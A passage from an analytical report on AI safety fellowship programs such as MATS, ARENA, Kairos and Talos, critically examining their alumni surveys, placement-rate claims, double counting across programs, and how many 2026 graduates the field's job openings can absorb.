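The last two columns can't be placement rates. Together they contain 187 entries for 106 people, so at least 81 people must appear in both. Some would overlap if MATS counts a safety team at a frontier lab as an AI safety organization, but that wouldn't explain why 81% of respondents appear to work at frontier labs. All 18 people in the summer 2025 extension are in the frontier lab column, even though they had only just begun an extension at MATS when the survey went out. The columns may record a looser connection, such as a mentor's employer, although MATS describes them in its notes as current employers.

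MATS's written summary doesn't match the table either. According to the summary, 50–80% or more of respondents in each cohort worked at an AI safety organization, while the table gives 83–100%. The published material doesn't show which is right.

The publication column is more believable, but the differences between cohorts mainly reflect how long each has had to publish. Among respondents whose latest phase was before summer 2025, 56 of 73 (77%) had published something since MATS, compared with 12 of 33 (36%) in the summer 2025 groups. This gap doesn't mean that MATS has become much worse at producing researchers.

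The fall in funding is also hard to interpret. Recent alumni had less time to win grants and may have needed fewer of them. People in the 2024 extension had to find outside funding to take part, but MATS later paid for the extension.

The individual rows are too small to compare. The spring 2024 extension had 36 participants, but only four are in the table, so one different answer would change a result by 25 percentage points. All four appear in the frontier-lab column, yet MATS's follow-up at the end of 2024 had found nobody who had reached a frontier lab as planned. Some may have moved to one since, but we can't tell from the table.

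MATS advises treating the survey as evidence of an upper bound on its impact, because engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer. That is sensible for the employment results, but the funding figure could be too low because MATS counted blank answers as "no".

The survey also asked what alumni thought MATS had done for them:

| What MATS provided | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Better research or technical skills | 32 |
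| A stronger résumé | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| A reference from a mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from staff | 13 |
| Other | 6 |

MATS concludes that connections and credentials mattered more than skills. Skills were alumni's most common single answer, but résumés, connections and references received 75 mentions combined, so the conclusion is defensible if it is reasonable to group those three. The distinction matters for estimating the program's effect because better skills add to what the field can do, while a stronger résumé may partly help one candidate get a job that another would have taken.

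### What alumni think would have happened otherwise

The 2024 survey contains most of MATS's published evidence on its counterfactual effect. Of its 72 respondents, 49 (68%) had published alignment research during or since the program. The survey reports that 78% said their publications "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. That percentage can't cover all 72 respondents, but it matches 38 of the 49 who had published. It is separate from the 78% of alumni in alignment work.

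MATS doesn't say how many people chose "possibly" and how many chose "probably". If all 38 chose "possibly", and that means a one-in-four chance that the work wouldn't exist without MATS, then MATS was responsible for the publications of about 10 of them. If all 38 chose "probably", and that means three in four, the number is about 29.

A publication is also easier to attribute to MATS than a career is. The question covered work done during the program, when fellows had a mentor and several months for research, and much of that work would not exist otherwise. The most common publication type was a LessWrong post, which can take far less time than an academic paper. One respondent was back at Imperial College, trying to turn an idea from MATS into a PhD project. MATS may have changed that person's research topic, but they were already doing a PhD.

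Fewer people reported that MATS had saved them time. Of the 49 people, five (10%) said it had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and seven (14%) by one to six months. Another four (8%) thought the quality was much higher because of MATS.

Respondents could apparently choose several of these answers, so the percentages can't be added together. One respondent, who had organized two conferences, said that probably no version would have happened without MATS, and also that MATS had sped them up by less than six months and by more than six months. These answers might refer to different conferences.

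The question about speed is closest to MATS's main aim of getting people into the field sooner, but the published answers are about how much sooner a paper appeared. MATS has not published an estimate of how much sooner its alumni found a job.

One respondent said that Apollo Research would not exist without MATS. The founder of Timaeus, another safety research organization, thought that something like its research agenda would probably have emerged anyway, but more than a year later. The founder of Cadenza Labs said that it probably would not exist in any form without MATS. If these answers are right, a few alumni who founded organizations account for a large part of MATS's effect, because those organizations also employ other people, and an average placement rate would barely reflect this.

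MATS also asked whether the program had done any harm. Most who answered said no or praised it, but one person said the experience had made them feel out of place in the field and slowed their involvement. Another thought they would have improved more as an engineer by staying in their old job. Alumni with experiences like these may be underrepresented among the 46% who replied.

### The stipend question

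Thirty percent of respondents said they would have joined MATS without a stipend, which was $4,800 a month in summer 2023. *Do AI safety talent programmes work* calls this possibly the most significant result in the survey, arguing that people willing to do a research fellowship unpaid are the most likely to have entered the field anyway.

That is a reasonable inference about their motivation, but it doesn't show what they would have achieved without the rest of the program. MATS also gave them a mentor, an office and peers, and people may have been willing to forgo the stipend because they valued these things. A highly motivated person without enough savings to cover rent might have had to say no. The result is better evidence that MATS selects committed people than that it has little effect on them.

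### Where the 80% comes from

In a 2025 recruitment post, MATS stated that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security. This is its best-known placement figure, and it is higher than any the 2024 survey can establish. MATS gave no method, response rate or definition for it.

The 80% figure may be an update of the survey's 78%, or it may come from a separate search for where alumni ended up. MATS hasn't said which. Kidd wrote in the 2024 comments that MATS was researching where each alumnus had ended up, because the survey data was incomplete and the information was usually public. A search like that would be much stronger evidence than a survey with a 46% response rate.

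The number of alumni is at least compatible with the 80 percent claim. Adding the winter 2023–24 cohort of 63 and the summer 2024 cohort of 90 to the first 157 alumni gives about 310 people, or fewer if some attended twice. Eighty percent of 310 is 248, and MATS said that more than 200 alumni worked at organizations including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute.

By January 2026, MATS said that approximately 80% of alumni "now work directly in AI safety/security", and it no longer limited this figure to people who graduated before 2025. The figure therefore included people who had finished only months earlier. About three-quarters of recent fellows continue into the extension. If MATS counts them as working in AI safety, its placement rate includes people whose research it is still funding.

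Kidd said in 2026 that MATS was preparing an updated impact analysis, but it doesn't appear to be public. He also said that Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS's impact in detail several times but hasn't published any of those investigations. In 2024, Kidd described a search for each alumnus. If MATS published how many people it found in each kind of work and how many it couldn't find, that could settle much of the uncertainty about placement.

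## Moving between programs: a dataset of 647 fellowship alumni

MATS's surveys follow the alumni of a single program, but some people go through several. For *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, Christopher Clay, a mathematics student at Bristol, examined the LinkedIn profiles of 647 current and former fellows from nine fellowships. Clay reports that 139 of them (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship.

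### How Clay built the dataset

Clay chose nine "late-stage" fellowships, meaning ones that could lead directly to a job. MATS, ERA, Pivotal and PIBBSS mainly train researchers. So do GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI) and IAPS (the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy), which work on policy. Talos, also in policy, and Tarbell, in journalism, focus more on finding people jobs. The ninth is Apart's research fellowship. Clay calls the selection somewhat arbitrary. In an earlier post, *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised for researchers*, Clay counted more than 20 full-time fellowships, so the dataset covers fewer than half.

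Clay probably published the dataset between autumn 2025 and early February 2026. Clay built it during a summer project, apparently in 2025, since the earlier post invites collaborators for that autumn or the summer of 2026. A copy of the dataset post was online by 12 February 2026. The 2026 audit of 17 programs gives the date as January 2024, which is almost certainly wrong. MATS had taken only about 220 people by then, so Clay's 218 MATS profiles would have been nearly all of them, yet Clay estimates that the dataset covers a third to a half of alumni.

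The coverage estimate looks about right. Kidd says MATS has supported 446 researchers, and Clay's 218 are 49% of that. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* mentions more than 200 fellows, so Clay's 84 are at most 42%. The dataset leaves out anyone who doesn't mention their fellowship on LinkedIn. One commenter suspected that many of these people had left AI safety for fields where employers are less likely to recognize the fellowship's name. Some senior people may also have removed it to get fewer unsolicited messages.

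### Who did another fellowship

| Fellowship | Profiles | Another fellowship before | Another fellowship after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 33 (15.1%) | 15 (6.9%) |
| GovAI | 118 | 15 (12.7%) | 12 (10.2%) |
| ERA | 84 | 8 (9.5%) | 17 (20.2%) |
| Pivotal | 67 | 8 (11.9%) | 10 (14.9%) |
| Talos | 62 | 11 (17.7%) | 12 (19.4%) |
| Apart | 52 | 6 (11.5%) | 9 (17.3%) |
| PIBBSS | 31 | 5 (16.1%) | 3 (9.7%) |
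| Tarbell | 21 | 1 (4.8%) | 0 |
| IAPS | 12 | 4 (33.3%) | 0 |
| All, as published | 647 | 80 (12.4%) | 72 (11.1%) |

The 80 and the 72 add up to 152, 13 more than the 139 people who did another fellowship, so 13 people did one both before and after the fellowship that put them in the dataset. The remaining 508 of the 647 alumni (78.5%) listed no second fellowship. Clay's list of moves between programs includes SPAR, AI Safety Camp and ARENA, so "another fellowship" seems to cover part-time projects and bootcamps too.

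The nine rows add up to 665 profiles, not 647. Clay doesn't explain the difference in the post, but 18 people may appear in two rows. More than 18 people must have done two of the nine programs, though, because Clay lists at least 43 moves between them. Nine of these moves were between GovAI and IAPS, yet only four of the 12 people in the IAPS row had done any other fellowship. Clay must have counted some people who did both in the GovAI row alone, which makes the percentages for IAPS, and perhaps for other programs, unreliable. Readers can't check this from the post because the raw data contains personal information and Clay shares it only on request.

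ERA and MATS differ most clearly. At the overall rate, about nine of the 84 ERA fellows would have gone on to another fellowship, but 17 did. Clay concludes that ERA may be a "feeder" for other programs, which is a little surprising because it is about as competitive as most of them. The before-and-after contrast within ERA is less certain. If each of the 25 ERA fellows who did another fellowship were equally likely to have done it before or after ERA, a split at least as uneven as 17 to 8 would occur about 11% of the time. For MATS, a split at least as uneven as 33 to 15 would occur about 1% of the time.

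Other factors besides prestige could explain why few MATS fellows go on to another fellowship. Three-quarters of its 2025 fellows stayed for the extension, so many people who wanted more supervised research could get it without changing programs. The dataset also includes current fellows, who haven't had time to do another program, and MATS's rapid growth increases their share of its total.

The most common moves were between MATS and SPAR and between GovAI and ERA, with 13 people each. Nine people moved between MATS and AI Safety Camp, nine between GovAI and IAPS, and seven each between MATS and ARENA and between GovAI and Talos. These counts combine both directions. Clay found the governance links more surprising because those programs are much smaller than MATS. ERA profiles one person who made such a move, Claire Dennis, who was an ERA fellow in 2023, later became a research scholar at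 GovAI, and now works on AI governance at Microsoft.

### Fellows who skipped the earlier stages

Career advice often assumes that people move from less selective programs to more selective ones. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* describes this progression. *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines*, a 2026 post, says that people with no other experience have little chance of getting into MATS and should try BlueDot, ARENA and SPAR first.

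In Clay's data, 567 of the 647 fellows (88%) listed no earlier fellowship. Even at MATS, there were only 29 moves to or from SPAR, AI Safety Camp and ARENA, which would account for 13% of MATS profiles if all of them were into MATS. Clay infers that fellowships mostly take people from outside the standard sequence of programs.

That inference may be too strong, because LinkedIn profiles are incomplete. Clay warns that people are much less likely to list less competitive programs. Many won't mention a reading group or a short introductory course, and a year of studying alone may not appear at all. The dataset is therefore almost no use for estimating how many fellows began with a course.

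The dataset is more informative about earlier fellowships. If profiles mentioned only half of these fellowships, the true share of people who had done one would be about 25%. Profiles would have to omit about three in four earlier fellowships for most fellows to have done one. Omissions on that scale are possible for unpaid, part-time projects but less plausible for full-time programs.

Some people also don't need the middle stages. One commenter on Clay's earlier post suggested applying to competitive paid fellowships straight after an introductory course, and applying to SPAR or AI Safety Camp only if those applications fail. Other people learn to do research at university, and PIBBSS recruits people at PhD level.

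People who do several programs don't necessarily take them in order of difficulty either. ERA's *Our Summer 2025 Fellows* includes Chris Leong, who had completed ARENA and a summer school and had facilitated courses for BlueDot. Leong then led an AI Safety Camp project and joined ERA to continue the same research, though many people use the fellowship to enter the field.

### One job, three placements

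Suppose Amira does a SPAR project, then the ERA fellowship, then MATS, and takes a research job at the UK AI Security Institute. Kairos, which runs SPAR, can count Amira among the people who found full-time roles after its programs, ERA can add Amira to its alumni page, and MATS can include Amira in its placement rate. All three would be correct, but anyone who added up their figures would count three new researchers instead of one, or four if Amira had started with a BlueDot course.

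This makes the three programs' combined total too high, though it doesn't make any one program's placement rate wrong, since Amira is an alumna of all three. It can also make training look cheaper than it is. If each program spent $20,000 on Amira, each could report a cost of $20,000 per placement, although training her cost $60,000 in total.

Clay's totals give a rough minimum for the possible double counting. The 647 people had done at least 647 + 80 + 72 = 799 fellowships. If 80% of them work in AI safety, and people with several fellowships are as likely to do so as the rest, the programs could together claim about 639 placements for 518 people, an overcount of 23%. Including introductory courses, and programs missing from people's profiles, would raise the overcount further.

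Published alumni lists give little information about movement between programs. ERA names 27 alumni and their employers, but not the other programs they went through. Four of the 27 are listed at GovAI, which runs its own fellowship, but the list doesn't give their roles. One of the four, Dennis, has since moved to Microsoft, according to the profile on the same page. Kairos says that many of the roughly 80 people it identified had been through only its own programs, which implies that others had not, but gives no number for either group.

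A shared record for each person would largely solve the problem. Kairos is piloting a database called Talent Commons, where several organizations share information about participants and job applicants, and hopes that people will also use it to track the impact of programs. Amira would then appear once, with her three programs listed. But people can opt out, so this database could also have gaps.

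### Where the alumni work

Clay also estimated that about 80% of alumni were working in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits. This estimate is much weaker than the counts of fellowships. Clay produced it quickly during the summer project, using AI tools to extract the data and then judging each person's case subjectively. When a commenter asked how the post defined AI safety work, Clay replied that the method was "eyeballing it a bit", with no formal definition.

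Clay pointed out that MATS reports a similar share, but agreed that it would be surprising if every fellowship did as well as MATS. The similarity provides little support for Clay's figure, because MATS's 80% is unexplained and its fellows make up a third of Clay's dataset.

The 80% also describes only people with a fellowship on their profile. If the alumni Clay couldn't find were half as likely to be in the field, the share among all alumni would be about 60% if the dataset covers half of them, and 53% if it covers a third. It is also unclear whether Clay counted people who had moved on to a second fellowship as working in AI safety. If none of the 72 people who did a later fellowship were counted that way, the 80% would fall to 69%. The real effect must be smaller, since many of the 72 had presumably finished and some had found jobs.

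Another commenter asked how many alumni worked at the companies building the most advanced AI, and how many of those worked on capabilities. Clay estimated that 4.5% of alumni, or around 30 people, worked at these companies and were not explicitly on a safety team. If none of them were among the 80% Clay judged to be in AI safety, they made up nearly a quarter of the rest.

The 4.5% could include people in security, policy or operations, so it is not an estimate of how many alumni do capabilities work. Clay has not published a breakdown by role or company. The 4.5% also isn't directly comparable with the capabilities figure in MATS's 2024 survey, which asked people about the work itself. It comes from the same quick coding as the 80%, and because it represents only about 30 people, ten mistakes would change it by a third.

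### Why people do a second fellowship

More than a tenth of fellows did another fellowship afterwards, which Clay thought was inefficient. In Clay's view, the nine programs are at roughly the same level, so a second one shouldn't be necessary. Each repeat also takes up a place and a mentor's time that could have gone to someone new.

One former applicant wrote in the comments that MATS and GovAI seemed to expect more experience than Pivotal, ERA and Talos. The table is consistent with this: MATS and GovAI fellows more often did another fellowship before than after, while the reverse was true for the other three programs. The differences at GovAI, Pivotal and Talos are only one to three people, so most of the evidence comes from MATS and ERA.

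A commenter on *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* suggested thinking of a fellowship as funding and mentorship for a career change. Some people need about three months of this support and others need six, so a second fellowship may just complete the transition. Another commenter compared doing several fellowships to doing several internships before graduating, and said about 10% of each MATS cohort had already done MATS. It is unclear whether Clay's figures include people who repeated the same program.

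*A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines* lists "fellowship hopping" among the problems with the current system, but adds that most of the people doing it are also applying for jobs, which can be hard to get. On that account, people take a second fellowship more because of the job market than because the first one failed to teach them something. The post suggests that many of them would be better off learning something that fellowships don't offer.

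Clay's published tables don't show how long people waited between fellowships, whether they changed subject, or whether employers turned them down in between. Someone moving from technical research to policy may need a second mentor, while someone repeating similar work after 20 failed job applications may mostly need an income. One commenter wondered how many people return mainly for the money and whether more grants would serve them better.

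## Placement figures from Kairos, ML4Good, ARENA, LASR Labs and Talos

Published figures for the smaller programs give placement rates ranging from roughly 8% of participants at Kairos, based on its count of alumni in jobs, to the 90% claimed by LASR Labs, a London research program that takes 12 to 16 people at a time. The programs admit people at different points in their careers, define placement differently and measure it at different times, so very little of this gap can be attributed to teaching.

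### Kairos: about 80 people in full-time roles

Kairos (2026) reported in September 2026 that around 80 people who had been through its programs were in full-time AI safety roles. The figure appeared in a post announcing a $50 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Staff started with the records of all past participants, used an AI agent to search for those in such roles, and checked each match by hand. They counted people only if they judged the employer to be committed to AI safety or AI policy, which Kairos describes as a relatively high bar.

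This method is more likely to undercount than to overcount. The manual check removed people the agent had wrongly included, but it couldn't restore anyone the agent had missed. The strict definition would also probably exclude doctoral students, people in a second fellowship and researchers living on grants. At MATS, 21 of the 56 survey respondents in alignment work were independent researchers, and few if any of them would meet Kairos's definition.

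Kairos doesn't give the total number of participants, but we can guess it from its growth figures. SPAR has grown fivefold under Kairos, to an expected 500 or more people in the latest round, so it started at about 100. Pathfinder grew from 15 organizers a semester to over 100. Kairos started in mid-2024, so if both programs run twice a year, about four rounds of each had finished by September 2026. If growth was steady, SPAR's four rounds had about 100, 150, 225 and 335 people, and Pathfinder's had about 15, 30, 55 and 100. That makes roughly 1,000 places, of which 80 is 8%.

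The true rate could easily be 5% or 15%. Kairos took over SPAR some time after it was founded, so there may have been only three rounds, which would shrink the denominator. The denominator would grow if staff also searched for people who did SPAR before the takeover. Someone who ran a university group and then did a SPAR project counts twice in the 1,000 places but at most once in the 80.

Recent participants also pull the rate down. On these assumptions, about 435 of the 1,000 places were in the round that had just finished. If none of those people had found a job yet, the 80 who had came from the remaining places, a rate of about 14%. Many Pathfinder organizers are students and may not want a full-time job until they graduate.

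Kairos believes that a large fraction of the 80 are in the field mainly because of its programs. It notes that it reaches people early, that many had done no other AI safety program, and that it surveys participants before and after. The first two points make the claim more plausible than it would be for a late-stage fellowship. But someone who had done only SPAR might have done something else if SPAR had rejected them.

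### From one to three years to five to nine months

When Kairos began, it estimated that the most promising people it supported would need one to three years to start having an impact. It now estimates five to nine months. The new estimate covers only roughly the top 10% of SPAR participants, or about 50 people in a round of 500, and the top 30% of Pathfinder organizers, as judged by staff.

Kairos's explanation is that people now feel more urgency about AI. It sees more of them dropping out of university to work on safety, or leaving well-paid jobs to study full-time. That may be right, but people studying full-time are still working towards a job in the field, and Kairos doesn't define "impact" precisely enough to show which of these moves count.

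Recent converts also seem to have moved quickly for a statistical reason. Suppose ten people finish a program together and enter the field one at a time, after 3, 6, 9 and so on up to 30 months. They take 16.5 months on average, but anyone who checks after nine months will find only the first three, who took an average of six. SPAR has grown so quickly that a large share of its alumni finished recently, and those who will need two years to enter the field can't have been counted yet.

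A fairer test would compare the share of each round working in the field nine months after finishing. A rise in that share between the 2024 and 2026 rounds would be good evidence that people are moving faster. Kairos bases its estimate on several lines of evidence that it doesn't describe in detail, and on staff noticing that many promising people were converting unusually fast.

The estimate influenced Kairos's decision to expand its support for university groups. Kairos had earlier considered a major shift away from early-career people because it feared that advanced AI would arrive before they could contribute.

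### ML4Good's bootcamps and its impact assessment

Kairos also considers short, in-person workshops the best way it knows to get people who have already heard of AI safety to switch to it full-time. ML4Good has run such bootcamps since 2022. ML4Good (2026) describes them as eight-day residential courses for about 20 people, free apart from travel, with separate tracks for technical work and for governance and strategy. It expects applicants to have already taken a first step, such as a BlueDot course.

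In 2026, prompted by the audit of 17 other programs, ML4Good published an impact assessment that it had previously used only in a funding application. The assessment gives the response rate of the alumni survey behind its results and estimates outcomes for people who didn't answer. It also gives a cost per outcome that includes overheads such as staff time, and describes the method's weaknesses beside the headline result.

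ML4Good's staff chose the outcomes before they sent out the alumni survey, though not before the bootcamps, so they couldn't pick whichever measure looked best. The assessment has no comparison group, but ML4Good aims to add one for its next cohort. When they apply, participants informally agree to answer later surveys, which should raise the response rate and leave less to estimate.

Any placement rate for ML4Good will be hard to compare over time because the mix of participants has changed. The early bootcamps were mainly for master's and PhD students. ML4Good now takes more people from industry, partly because advanced AI is forecast to arrive sooner and partly with placement in mind. Experienced engineers can usually start a job sooner than students who are partway through a degree, so the placement rate could rise even if the eight days of teaching stayed the same.

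ML4Good's recruitment post lists the UK AI Security Institute, the European Commission and MATS among the places its alumni have gone. An alumnus at MATS could be a staff member or a fellow who is still in training, so the list may not consist only of jobs.

### ARENA: jobs on the last day

ARENA's full-time bootcamp in London lasts five weeks, and the first week is optional. ARENA's impact reports rely on surveys that participants fill in before the bootcamp and on its last day.

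| | Autumn 2024 | Spring 2025 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | – | about 350 | about 370 |
| Selected from that round | – | 33 | 34 |
| Took part | 33 | 28 | 29 |
| Had a full-time position | 4 | 8 | none reported |
| Applying or planning to apply | 24 | 19 | 24 or 25 |

ARENA reports that four of its 33 participants in autumn 2024 (12%) had full-time AI safety roles by the end. In spring 2025 the figure was eight out of 28 (29%), but ARENA explains that most of the eight already held their positions when they arrived and came because the material would help them do those jobs. Some of the positions were PhD places.

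"Most" of eight means at least five. If we exclude five people who had their positions beforehand, three of the remaining 23 found a position, or 13%. If more than five had positions beforehand, the rate is lower.

For the early 2026 cohort, ARENA reports no confirmed offers. Four participants were in hiring processes, and one of them said this was a direct result of the bootcamp. In the summary, another 24 were applying for jobs or planning to, but the main text lists 14 applying and 11 planning to, which makes 25. The summary's figure fits better, because adding the four in hiring processes and one person who worked part-time on alignment and didn't want to go full-time gives exactly 29.

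The number of people with positions therefore fell from eight to none, but there is little reason to think the teaching got worse. Both rounds covered the same main topics in the same order. Participants' average enjoyment rating rose from 9.3 to 9.7 out of 10, and ARENA considered the 2026 round arguably its best under that period's funding.

The difference more likely comes from who attended. The 2025 cohort included eight alignment researchers and 11 people who had or were pursuing technical PhDs. The 2026 cohort had three safety researchers and seven current or recent doctoral students. It also had a large group of mid-career software engineers hoping to change fields, and few employers could have hired them within five weeks. A survey six months later might show that the 2026 bootcamp led to more career changes than the 2025 one.

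ARENA also selects for the outcome a placement rate measures. One of its two main admission criteria is how likely an applicant is to go into AI safety instead of general AI development. In 2026, participants' average confidence that the field was right for them was 8.3 out of 10 when they arrived and 8.7 when they left. A later placement rate would partly reflect how well staff had predicted applicants' plans.

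Almost all of ARENA's drop-off happened before the bootcamp began. Nine of the 34 people selected in 2026 (26%) couldn't attend, as did five of the 33 in 2025 (15%). In 2026, ARENA also took four people who had impressed it in earlier rounds but hadn't been able to come. Attendance was high once the bootcamp started, averaging 96% a day in 2025, and all 29 participants in 2026 answered the final survey. In BlueDot's online course, by comparison, about a quarter to a third of participants missed the last learning session. Someone who has traveled to London and set aside five weeks has much more reason to finish than someone with a weekly video call.

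ARENA reports an estimate of how much faster participants learned, but not of how much sooner they found work. The 2026 participants estimated that covering the four-week bootcamp's material alone would have taken them about 9.4 weeks, and the 2025 participants estimated 9.3. A saving of about five weeks is modest, but it may understate the benefit for people who would have given up on their own. One 2025 participant had tried the material at home and was losing momentum after the first week.

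Even a later search of alumni profiles would need careful interpretation. Liza Tennant took part in ARENA's spring 2025 bootcamp and was also a guest speaker in its reinforcement learning week. By early 2026, Tennant was a researcher at Google DeepMind and came back to speak to the second cohort after that bootcamp. A profile search would show an ARENA participant at a leading AI company, but not that Tennant already knew enough to teach part of the course, and the job title alone doesn't show whether the work is on safety.

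### A part-time alternative

Full-time programs also select for people who can attend. TARA's report on its first cohort, *Widening AI Safety's talent pipeline by meeting people where they are*, argues that this shuts out many skilled engineers and researchers. TARA, the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator, is a 14-week part-time program for people who can't interrupt their work or studies, or leave their families, for months. The report is both a guide for copying the program and an appeal for funding.

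Counting jobs on the last day, as ARENA does, would be a poor way to measure TARA's results. TARA participants can keep their existing jobs during the program, so they have less need to find a new one by the end. They may also have mortgages or children, which make it harder to take a short grant or an overseas fellowship. TARA could teach as well as ARENA and still have a lower placement rate for years.

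### LASR Labs and Talos

The two highest claims from these smaller programs come from documents meant to attract applicants or donors. LASR Labs states in recruitment posts that 90% of its alumni have "gone on to work in AI safety/security". It has published no retrospective or impact report that would show how many alumni the percentage covers or how staff learned what those alumni were doing.

"Gone on to work" can include someone who spent three months at a safety organization and then left the field, whereas MATS's 80% counts alumni who "now" work in it. For a fixed group of alumni, people leaving the field lowers the share who work in it now but not the share who have ever worked in it. "Security" could also cover jobs with only a loose connection to AI safety.

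Still, 90% is possible for a small program that trains people in research shortly before they look for research jobs. With 50 alumni, it would mean 45 people. If LASR Labs published the number of alumni and an anonymized list of their roles, readers could check the claim quickly.

Talos gives a placement figure of 70% (58 of 83 alumni) in a donation appeal. This is more useful than LASR Labs' 90% because Talos includes the underlying counts. The denominator appears to be all alumni, not just those who answered a survey, and one person changes the result by only 1.2 percentage points.

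The 58 people counted as placed may include some who were in another fellowship rather than a job, which matters more than the exact count. In Clay's dataset of fellowship alumni, 12 of the 62 Talos fellows (19%) had later done another fellowship. At the same rate, 16 of the 83 alumni would have done so. If all 16 were still in those fellowships and Talos had counted them as placed, removing them would leave 42 of 83 (51%). The actual correction would be smaller, since many of them must have finished by then, and it would be zero if Talos counted only jobs. One would also expect a high placement rate from a fellowship that focuses on finding people jobs.

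### The claims side by side

The admission rates below are approximate, and a dash means there is no comparable figure. The Kairos row uses the reconstructed total of 1,000 places. Its admission rate is also an estimate, based on about 335 places and 2,400 applications in the round before the latest one.

| Program | Share admitted | Denominator | What counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kairos | 14% (SPAR) | About 1,000 places | Full-time role at a core safety organization | 8% |
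| ARENA, autumn 2024 | – | 33 participants | Full-time safety role on the last day | 12% |
| ARENA, spring 2025 | 9% | 28 participants | Confirmed full-time position, including PhDs | 29% |
| ARENA, early 2026 | 9% | 29 participants | Confirmed job offer on the last day | None reported |
| BlueDot, 2026 claim | – | "Graduates" | "Impactful role" within six months | 25% |
| BlueDot, 2022 class | 76% | 342 people offered places | Roughly full-time safety work two years later | 36% |
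| MATS, 2024 survey | 33% (summer 2022) | 72 respondents | Working or interning on alignment | 49% |
| MATS, same survey | 33% (summer 2022) | 72 respondents | The same, plus independent research | 78% |
| Talos | – | 83 alumni | Placed, by Talos's count | 70% |
| LASR Labs | – | Alumni, number not given | Has gone on to work in AI safety or security | 90% |

The MATS survey alone gives rates from 22% to 78%, depending on whether independent research counts and whether alumni who didn't reply stay in the denominator. Kairos's definition would probably lower the 22% further by excluding the interns. The choice of definition and denominator can therefore account for most of the difference between the lowest and highest rates in the table.

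Selectivity only partly explains the differences in placement rates. ARENA admitted about 9% of applicants in both 2025 and 2026, but eight people in one cohort had positions and nobody in the other reported one. BlueDot offered places to 76% of applicants in 2022, and 36% of that class were in the field two years later, a higher rate than for any of the three ARENA cohorts. Admission rates also don't show whether the people admitted already had a job in AI safety, wanted one immediately or still had two years of university left.

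The time between finishing a program and being counted varies just as much. ARENA asked participants on the last day, and BlueDot checked after two years. Kairos counted everyone at once, including people who had finished a few months earlier. ARENA's rates would almost certainly rise if it waited a year, although some of the increase would come from fellowships its alumni did in the meantime.

Programs at different stages can also count the same person, so someone may be in both Kairos's 8% and LASR Labs' 90%. Kairos's denominator includes organizers and SPAR participants who never applied to a research fellowship, while LASR Labs' includes only people who applied and got in.

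## From fellowship to job: openings and candidates in 2026

Placement rates also depend on how many jobs there are. In 2026, fellowships will probably train more people than the field can hire, even though some employers leave roles open for months because they can't find the right person.

### Fellowship graduates

In April 2026, Kairos and Constellation, which runs a shared workspace for AI safety researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area, estimated that about 20 research fellowships would train 2,000 to 2,500 people that year. They also counted roughly seven fellowships for other roles, such as operations, communications and program management, and expected these to train about 300 people. They didn't break down either total by program.

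The first total implies an average of 100 to 125 people per research fellowship, which is high. MATS had 120 places in one of its three rounds a year, but programs such as LASR Labs are far smaller. The total is easier to explain if it includes SPAR, which takes 500 or more people a round. But SPAR is part-time, so many of its participants won't be looking for work when they finish.

### The size of the field

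*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) gives the most detailed headcount, listing AI safety organizations and estimating the full-time staff at each. The total is about 1,100 people, with 600 in technical work and 500 in governance, advocacy and other non-technical work. A similar estimate for 2022 was 400, so the total grew by about 40% a year.

The analysis itself gives slower growth, at about 21% a year for technical staff and 30% for non-technical staff. However, the list has only one staff figure per organization, so the growth curves apparently use each organization's present size for every year since it was founded. They would then include growth from new organizations but not from hiring at existing ones.

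The headcount is probably too low, too. It covers only organizations that focus on AI safety, so it misses many academics who work on the subject elsewhere. In a database of AI safety papers, only 150 of the 954 from 2026 were backed by a recognized safety organization or funder. A commenter from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which is listed with 10 people, put the real number at about 18. The list also overcounts in places. Someone at a Cambridge research center listed with 25 people thought that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant.

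Later estimates are higher but vaguer. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* puts the field at 1,100 to a few thousand people, and Erwan of BlueDot estimated two to three thousand in October 2026.

### Graduates per opening

The number of openings in a year is roughly:

openings = people in the field × (growth rate + share who leave)

Nobody has published the share who leave, so the table assumes 10%. The first column uses the 2025 headcount and 25% growth, which is between the two published rates. The second uses the middle of Erwan's range and 40% growth.

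| | Smaller field, slower growth | Larger field, faster growth |
|---|---|---|
| People in the field | 1,100 | 2,500 |
| New positions | 275 | 1,000 |
| Replacements for people who leave | 110 | 250 |
| Openings in a year | 385 | 1,250 |

Adding the 300 others to the midpoint of 2,250 research fellows gives 2,550 graduates. In Clay's dataset, 11% of fellows later did another fellowship. If the same share of the 2026 graduates do so instead of looking for a job, about 2,270 remain. We guess that a third of those will go back to a degree or already have a job, which would leave about 1,500 people looking for work.

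There would then be 1.2 to 3.9 new graduates for every opening. Employers also hire people who have never done a fellowship. If half the openings go to them, the range rises to 2.4 to 7.8, not counting anyone who has been looking since 2025. With that much competition, a placement may only mean that one graduate got a job that another would otherwise have got.

Hiring could be faster than this, but the larger field would have to grow by 50%, and the smaller one by 126%, for all 1,500 to find jobs within a year, even with no outside hires. The placement rates of about 80% that MATS and Clay give for earlier alumni will therefore be hard to repeat across the whole 2026 group. Eighty percent of 2,550 is 2,040 people, and the field could take in that many only if a large share already worked in it or went on to grants, PhDs and further fellowships that count as safety work.

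### Vacancies and applicants

Advertised vacancies give a partial check on these numbers. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) lists 69 roles open at eight AI safety organizations on 17 June 2026, taken from their own hiring systems. If a role typically stays open for three months, those eight would fill about 276 roles a year, or 138 if it stays open for six. The field has more than 100 organizations, so the lower estimate of 385 openings may be too low, unless these eight do an unusually large share of the hiring or often fail to fill their roles.

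About four of the 69 roles (6%) were clearly aimed at newcomers, meaning that the title included a word such as "intern", "fellow" or "junior", or the advertisement asked for no more than two years' experience. About 32 (46%) had a senior title, such as director or chief of staff. The other 33 or so had neither, and some of them might go to a recent fellow. Only 11 of the 69 advertisements stated a minimum number of years' experience, and the median minimum was four. The 6% is therefore closer to a minimum than an estimate of the share of jobs a newcomer could get, although some of those four roles may themselves be internships or fellowships.

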